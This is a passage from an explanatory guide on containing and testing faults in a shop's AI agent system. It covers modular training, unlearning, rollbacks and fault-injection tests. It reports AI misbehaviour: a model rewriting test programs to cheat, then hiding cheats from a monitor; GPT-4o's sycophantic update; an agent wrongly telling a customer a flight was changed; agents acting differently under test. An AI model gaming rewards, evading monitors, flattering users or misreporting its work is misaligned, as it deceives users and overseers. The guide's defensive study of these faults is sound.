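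Routing also removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The model's general ability fell as much as if it had been trained with about 5% less compute. The removal was hard to reverse. Restoring the biology took 350 steps of further training, as many as for a model that had never seen articles on biology or related subjects. It took only 50 steps when the model had instead been treated with a method that tries to erase knowledge after training.

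*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model with removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A shared core stays on for every request. With full labels, switching modules off gave results close to those of five separate models trained on filtered data, but required only one training run.

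The boundary held less well for general abilities. With half of the labels missing, the model still predicted text on the removed topics as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. Filtering the data left more ability, equivalent to 85% of the way through. Much of the remaining ability is probably general skill with language, which no topic module contains. Roland's largest model had 5 billion parameters, and nobody knows how well the boundaries would hold during the later training that turns such a model into an assistant, which is when emergent misalignment arises.

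### Routing a behaviour

The shop cares more about removing a bad habit than about removing virology knowledge. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove cheating in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles and rewarded it whenever its solution passed a test program that the model could rewrite. An automatic monitor caught only the crudest of three ways to cheat.

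When Ward and colleagues penalised the crude cheats that the monitor caught, the model stopped using them and switched to hidden cheats on about 26% of attempts. They then left the reward unchanged and routed the flagged attempts into an adapter, a small set of added weights. With the adapter attached, the model used the crude cheat on up to 38% of attempts. With it removed, the model's overall cheating rate was 1.6%, below the 4.7% it started with, and it solved about 16 percentage points more of the puzzles on which cheating was impossible. The hidden cheats never developed, possibly because the crude one already earned the full reward.

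The method often left models worse at the task than penalties did, partly because useful skills can end up in the adapter and are lost when it is removed. If a model cheats on every attempt during training, it has no honest attempts to learn from. Ward and colleagues picked test settings in which penalties were known to fail, so the comparison doesn't show how often a developer would need routing.

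### Experts and adapters

Engineers can also train the parts separately and then join them into a working model. In *FlexOlmo* (2025), several data owners start with the same public model, already trained on a trillion tokens. Each owner trains a copy on 50 billion tokens of their own, and the resulting expert modules form one model that uses four of its eight experts at a time. A smaller version with four experts averaged 46.7 on 24 tasks without joint training, and 47.8 after optional training of the router that picks the experts.

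One owner's bad data can't alter another owner's expert during training. But every expert started from the same public model, so a fault in that model affects them all. Removing the shared part is not practical. Roland and colleagues tested DEMix, which has expert modules and no shared core, and it did badly on topics with little data because each module had to learn basic language by itself.

Detachable adapters separate the core from the modules most sharply. Engineers train the core, freeze it, and then train a small adapter for each topic, so an adapter's data cannot change the core. In Roland's tests with full labels, adapters matched routed modules at both keeping and removing topics. They did worse than routed modules when more than one adapter was attached, which generally lowered performance, and when labels were missing, because unlabelled examples went straight into the core.

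All of these methods make a module easy to reset, but they don't make it a fault containment region. They control where a network stores what it learns. While a module is attached, its output still mixes with everything else the network computes, and the methods don't control what it does there. Ward's adapter affected the whole model's behaviour until someone removed it.

The shop can come closer to partitioning the model by loading a different adapter for each agent. Suppose its supplier lets it train an adapter for the email agent on old replies, some of which were rude or dishonest. The email agent might then misbehave in many ways, but the refund agent never loads that adapter. Detaching the adapter would return the email agent to the supplier's standard model within minutes.

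### Going back to an earlier version

A company can still reset a model that has no removable modules by returning to an earlier version. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The update reached everyone by Friday 25 April, and the problem was clear by Sunday. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

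The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone, and OpenAI thought the combination may have caused the flattery. The rollback removed all of them, good and bad, because they were in the same set of weights.

Releasing the update gradually might not have helped. OpenAI had already tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and went ahead. A rollback can't begin until someone notices a problem. It also leaves everything written in the meantime untouched, so a shop using that model would still have had to clean up its agents' memory.

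### Retraining one part

Rolling back discards everything learned since the earlier version. Sharded training aims to remove a single bad record instead. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, designed it for people who want a company to delete their data. They call it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

1. Divide the training data into shards, with each record in only one.
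2. Train a separate model on each shard, and let the models exchange nothing.
3. Feed each model its shard in slices, and save a copy before every new slice.
4. To answer a question, ask all the models and take a majority vote.

To remove a record, engineers retrain only the model that saw it, starting from the copy saved before that record's slice. The resulting system could have come from training without the record, a stronger guarantee than any edit to the weights can give. The vote also offers some protection before anyone notices a problem, since 19 sound models can outvote one that learned from a bad record.

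With 20 equal shards, removing one record means retraining on at most 5% of the data. Ten random records might share a shard or fall into ten different ones. A given shard avoids any one of them with probability 0.95, and avoids all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The expected number of shards to retrain is

20 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 8

which is about 40% of the data. The saving shrinks quickly as the number of records grows:

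| Random records to remove | Shards to retrain | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 8 | 40% |
| 20 | 13 | 64% |
| 60 | 19 | 95% |

This fits Bourtoule's finding that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than about three removals per shard. However, bad records often come from one source. If engineers put everything from that source in one shard, they can remove thousands of records with 5% of the computation needed to retrain the whole model.

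On a simple dataset of purchases, SISA removed eight records 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of images with 1,000 categories, removing 39 records was only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points because each model had seen too few examples of each category. Starting every model from a shared model already trained on other data reduced the accuracy drop to about 2 points, but SISA can't remove a fault from that shared model.

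### Why large language models rarely use it

Each of these drawbacks is worse for large language models. *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024) points out that the computation needed to answer grows with the number of shards, so 20 shards mean running 20 models for every customer. *CodeUnlearn* (2024) argues that isolated shards also prevent a language model from learning necessary connections across the whole text. Voting is also awkward because 20 models will rarely write the same email.

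Retraining even one shard is expensive. If a full training run cost $100 million, removing one bad record would cost up to $5 million, and removing ten random ones would cost about $40 million. The same false claim may also appear on hundreds of websites, and therefore in every shard. A developer also has to choose sharding before training starts, and *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls it impractical for a finished model.

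SISA is more realistic for small additions to a model. If the shop trained its email adapter on old replies, it could train a separate adapter on each year's replies and use only the newest. A bad batch from 2024 would then affect only that year's adapter, which the shop could retrain with little compute.

### Faults to handle outside the weights

Changing the weights can fix a fault if somebody knows which training data caused it and the developer either confined that data to a removable part of the model or can afford to retrain. Few of the shop's faults meet those conditions. Even after perfect removal, Shilov and colleagues expect that a user could restore the deleted knowledge for one conversation by pasting it into the prompt. The 90-day note also works through the model's input, since the model never learned the false rule in training.

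| Fault | Why a change to the weights is not enough | What the shop needs instead |
|---|---|---|
| A false note in shared memory | The error is in the input | A check against the written policy, and a memory reset |
| A general tendency to misread dates | The skill is in the core that every task uses | An ordinary program that compares the dates |
| Misbehaviour that only one prompt format triggers | The supplier's tests may never reveal it | Limits on what each agent can do |
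| A bad update from the supplier | The shop can't change the weights or force a rollback | A fixed model version if the supplier offers one, and otherwise staff |
| Refunds and emails already sent | They are outside the model | The payment service's records, and corrections to customers |

A second model from a different company would give the shop another way to replace a faulty one, as long as the two don't share the fault. Before paying for one, the shop should ask its current supplier how long it keeps old versions available, because the shop can't roll back to a working version that the supplier has withdrawn.

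## Testing that the boundaries hold

Even if the supplier keeps an old version of the model available, the shop won't know whether it can switch back until it tries. Its other protections are also untested. Nobody has checked that the refund agent can't edit orders or that staff can restore the backups. The shop can start with permissions, which are the easiest to test, then inject faults, remove shared dependencies and finally rehearse a recovery.

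### Permissions in both directions

Jarmak recommends testing each permission in both directions. An agent using its ordinary identity (its normal account and passwords) should fail when it attempts a forbidden action. An agent using an escalated identity, which carries temporary extra permission, should be able to take the one intended action but no related ones. For example, after confirming that a payment is refused, a tester still needs to check that a legitimate refund works and that the permission for it allows nothing else.

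Suppose the refund agent receives permission to refund one $60 coat within ten minutes:

| Identity | What the tester tries | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Refund agent without a task | Refund the coat | Refused |
| Refund agent with the permission | Refund $60 for the coat | Paid once |
| Refund agent with the permission | Refund $61, refund another order, edit the order, or pay after ten minutes | Refused each time |
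| Email agent, through the scheduler | Delete a dummy backup | Refused |

To show that a boundary holds, the payment service or the storage system has to refuse the forbidden command itself. If a tester asks the agent to delete a backup and the agent declines, the test shows only that the model declined this time. The tester should send the delete command directly to the storage system, using the agent's own password. The backup has to be a dummy, because the command will delete it if the boundary is missing.

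Checking permissions doesn't have to slow a system down. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) sent 100 actions with invalid or outdated permission to several versions of an agent system. The version without a check carried out all 100, while the simplest version that checked first carried out none and was no slower.

### Killing a worker at the worst moment

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault and watching the result. It can show what happens when something breaks partway through, which permission tests don't. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that many faults in communication between agents are too rare or too dependent on timing to wait for.

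Jarmak advises writing down the claim before the test. For the shop, it could be that if the harness crashes during a refund, the customer gets the money exactly once and the log ends up showing the payment. The tester then kills the harness at five points:

1. Before it sends the refund request.
2. After it sends the request, but before the payment service pays.
3. After the service pays, but before the harness receives the reply.
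4. After the reply arrives, but before the harness records the payment.
5. After it records the payment.

The third and fourth points matter most, because they fall between the payment and its record. Killing the harness about two seconds in would usually miss them. The test version needs a built-in pause at each point, and a trial counts only if the tester confirms afterwards that the harness was killed there.

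The tester should also run the same kills on a naive version that restarts from the beginning with a new reference number. That version should pay twice whenever the crash comes after the payment, and if it doesn't, the test is faulty. *Nexus* (2026) describes a similar experiment that killed an agent just after an outside service had completed the third of six stages. Without a journal of finished work, six runs repeated 18 stages in total.

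Xu tested crashes on a larger scale, injecting ten classes of fault in 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. A separate record at the target service showed what had happened. The full system logged each action before starting it, used stable identifiers that the service recognised, and checked unfinished actions with the service after a crash. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, it never repeated an action, while each of three simpler versions repeated an action in 117 of them.

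Xu then switched off only the step that checks the outcome with the service. The system still repeated no actions, but after all 100 crashes that followed a completed action, it couldn't determine whether the action had taken place. This version would have passed a test that counted only double payments, although staff would have had to investigate every case. The full system handled only about a seventh as many operations per second as the simplest version, and when Xu made its evidence log fail, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved.

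One successful restart is weak evidence that the boundary holds. Jarmak cites tests of data-processing systems in which the effect of a crash changed after repeated crashes, so the shop should kill the same harness several times in a row. The shop should also delay some of the payment service's replies until after the harness has retried, because the agents in Li's tests handled late requests far worse than lost ones.

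### Planting plausible wrong values

Agents notice crashes more easily than plausible wrong values. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models on 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel and handling support tickets. In most trials, one tool call went wrong: the call timed out, the tool disappeared, the tool rejected a renamed field, or it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20–60%.

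| What the tool returned | Trials in which the agent reported a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 26.8% |

The last row matters because agents sometimes report problems when no one has injected a fault, so some of the 58.8% is probably coincidence. Adding a prompt line telling agents to check each result didn't improve detection. A team that injected only crashes would overestimate how well its agents detect faults.

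A tester can make a plausible wrong value by changing one detail in a correct output, such as "30 days" to "90 days". Yu and colleagues had a model do this, telling it to make the smallest fluent edit to a name, relation, date or quantity and change nothing else. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) also recommends replaying failures from earlier trials. The shop should plant errors in notes, tool results and the orchestrator's instructions, because a different check guards each.

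After a fix, the tester should repeat the same fault. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a tool that holds every tool response constant except the altered one, so a developer can compare runs from before and after the fix. The model's output may still vary, so one better run doesn't prove that the fix worked.

A tool can also return a success message when nothing has happened. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) included this fault in 1,191 runs with airline and retail tasks. In one example, the agent told a customer it had changed a flight, and only then looked up the reservation and found it unchanged.

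In 44 runs, an agent relied on a false value and also saw evidence against it. In 27 of these, the evidence appeared only after the agent had first used the value. The timing affects the remedy. If the refund agent pays before it looks up the policy, the harness can force the look-up to come first. If the agent reads the correct policy and still pays, the decision should move to an ordinary program.

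### Removing each shared dependency

Injected faults test the links the shop knows about, but removing a dependency can reveal others. Google does this with Chubby, a service many of its other programs rely on. According to *Why Google Crashes their own Service*, engineers deliberately shut Chubby down if it has been far more reliable than its target. A target of 99.995%, for example, allows about 26 minutes of outage a year. During the shutdown, other teams find out which of their programs fail without Chubby.

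The shop can block one cell's connection to a dependency and leave the other nine cells connected. Before each test, it should use its map to list what will stop. Without shared memory, refunds should continue. Without the hosted model, all three agents should stop, but the returns form, log and stop control should keep working. If anything else stops, the map is missing a dependency.

The block should last longer than any saved copy of the data stays usable. In OpenAI's 2024 outage, services kept working for about 20 minutes on saved addresses, so a five-minute block would have missed the problem. The shop should also try two kinds of block, one that refuses connections at once and one that accepts them but never replies, because the second tests the time-outs. To remove an agent, it can make that agent return only a placeholder, as Yu and colleagues did with one agent at a time.

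These drills test only the arrows in the needs graph, so they don't replace planted errors.

### Rehearsing recovery without the normal tools

Cloudflare had emergency access before its 2025 outages, but only a handful of people could use it, and it gave them only some of the tools they needed. The company ran exercises for small teams before its drill with more than 200 people. A separate communications team practised writing updates for customers, because the company hadn't always turned engineers' observations during an incident into clear public messages.

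For the shop's rehearsal, someone switches off the harness server in a test copy of the system and withholds the administrator's password. A member of staff who didn't write the recovery instructions then has to:

1. Cancel the refund agent's password at the payment service.
2. Find the fault's first appearance in the log.
3. Restore the orders and shared memory to a spare server.
4. Compare the restored orders with the payment service's records.
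5. Process five refunds without any agent.

The first recovery attempt may fail for a simple reason, such as the instructions being on the server that is down. The recovery steps also need testing because they can cause harm themselves. Jarmak cites cloud incidents in which the repair, rather than the original fault, caused the severe failure. A clean-up script could cause such a failure at the shop by deleting refund records that it wrongly treats as duplicates.

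### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Share of faults contained | Faults with no effect past the planned boundary, divided by all faults that reached their target | Including faults that never reached their target |
| Time from alert to stop | From the alert to the last harmful payment or email | Stopping the clock when someone presses the button |
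| Healthy work kept | Unaffected conversations that finish normally, divided by all unaffected conversations | Blaming the fault for ordinary variation |
| Restore time | From the stop until customers get correct service from checked data | Stopping the clock when the program restarts |

Suppose a tester tries to plant 40 wrong notes, but a bug in the test keeps 12 from reaching shared memory. If the shop contains 21 of the other 28, its containment rate is 75%. Counting the 12 failed attempts as contained would raise the rate to 83%. This is a realistic problem, since Kraishan's missing-tool fault took effect in only 71% of its trials.

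Runs can also differ a lot without a fault. When Kraishan ran the same task twice with no fault, both runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The shop therefore needs fault-free runs for comparison before it can say how much healthy work a fault destroyed.

A warning doesn't count as containment, because in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, no warning led to the whole error being removed. It also helps to record how far each escaped fault spread. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) counts the later stages that a fault corrupts and calls this number the cascade radius. In a chain of calculations, an agent worked around a broken tool, so the radius was zero. Corrupted context spoiled every later stage, and retrying didn't help because the context was still corrupted.

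The shop should report the four measures together, because a response can contain a fault completely and still lose healthy work. Stopping every agent loses all of it, and in Airlock's main tests, responses that contained every fault kept between 38% and 100% of healthy work.

### What a clean result proves

If each fault has probability p of escaping, the chance of seeing no escapes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For small p, this gives the same rule of thumb that the shop used for its sampled conversations:

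p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

The shop's fault hypothesis allows for five wrong notes a day, which gives these results:

| Trials without an escape | The escape rate could still be | A wrong note could escape as often as |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | Every 2 days |
| 100 | 3% | Every week |
| 300 | 1% | Every 20 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Every 200 days |

One escape in 300 trials raises the upper bound to about 1.6%. If the shop then fixes the problem, it has to start counting again, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

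The formula also requires independent trials, and repeated tests of similar cases aren't independent. Li recorded no duplicates for gpt-6-astra in roughly 210 episodes with faults that an immediate check could resolve. The formula would put the upper bound on the duplicate rate at 1.4%, but Li put it at 9% because the episodes came from only twelve task templates. Xu also warns against treating thousands of trials based on 24 cases as thousands of independent cases.

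If a tester runs each case m times and the results for one case have correlation r, n trials give about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With 30 wrong notes, ten runs of each and r = 0.5, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and the upper bound is 5.5% instead of 1%. The shop would learn much more by running 300 different notes once each.

### Where the tests can mislead

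Even 3,000 clean trials cover only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to inject. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) tests software that checks agents' actions, using a list of faults that came with the test suite. It acknowledges that the experiment therefore measures whether the checks catch the faults they were built to catch.

For permissions, the shop can avoid much of this problem by testing harmful actions directly, without imagining what would cause them. A tester can replace the refund agent with a short program that requests every kind of refund the payment service might accept. If the spending limits hold against this program, it doesn't matter why a real agent would misbehave. Misleading sentences are harder to test because no program can try them all, so the shop needs examples from real incidents and from people who didn't write the checks.

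Agents may also behave differently in a test. When Li removed an instruction to perform every action exactly once, the weaker and faster models duplicated markedly more actions, while the strongest didn't change. Recovery from tool errors fell from 100% to 70% when Chen and colleagues presented the same calculations as a loan application. The shop should therefore plant faults in copies of real conversations, with the usual prompts and nothing that marks them as tests. This matters little for limits outside the model, because a tester can check them without an agent.

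Finally, a passing test applies only to the system as it was that day. A week later, a developer might give the scheduler its old password back. Cloudflare tries to prevent this drift with mandatory engineering rules, and AI reviewers flag code that may break them. Rules help with known mistakes, but Jarmak recommends retesting permissions after any change to a role, scope, delegation path or tool endpoint.

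### A test plan for the shop

| Test | What the shop does | It passes if | Repeat after a change to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Tries each allowed action and its neighbours with every agent's password | Only the intended actions work | A role, password, tool or handoff |
| Crashes | Kills the harness 20 times at each of the five points, with varied orders | Each customer gets one payment and the log agrees | The harness, retry settings, log or payment service |
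| Wrong values | Plants 300 different wrong notes in a test cell | The check finds each within an hour, and none leads to a refund | The model, shared prompts, memory or returns policy |
| Removal | Blocks each shared dependency for an hour in one cell | Only the predicted parts stop | A supplier, server or shared service |
| Recovery | Runs the rehearsal without the normal tools | Refunds stop within five minutes, and correct service returns within four hours | Backups, emergency accounts or the staff who hold them |

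The shop should also repeat the relevant tests after any real incident and add that incident to the list of faults. It should rerun the whole plan every three months even if there has been no incident, because suppliers can make changes without telling anyone.

If the shop has only one day for testing, it should test the permissions that could let an agent reach the backups, and then try restoring one. Staff can correct a wrong refund the following week, but if an agent deletes a backup, they may never recover the orders in it.
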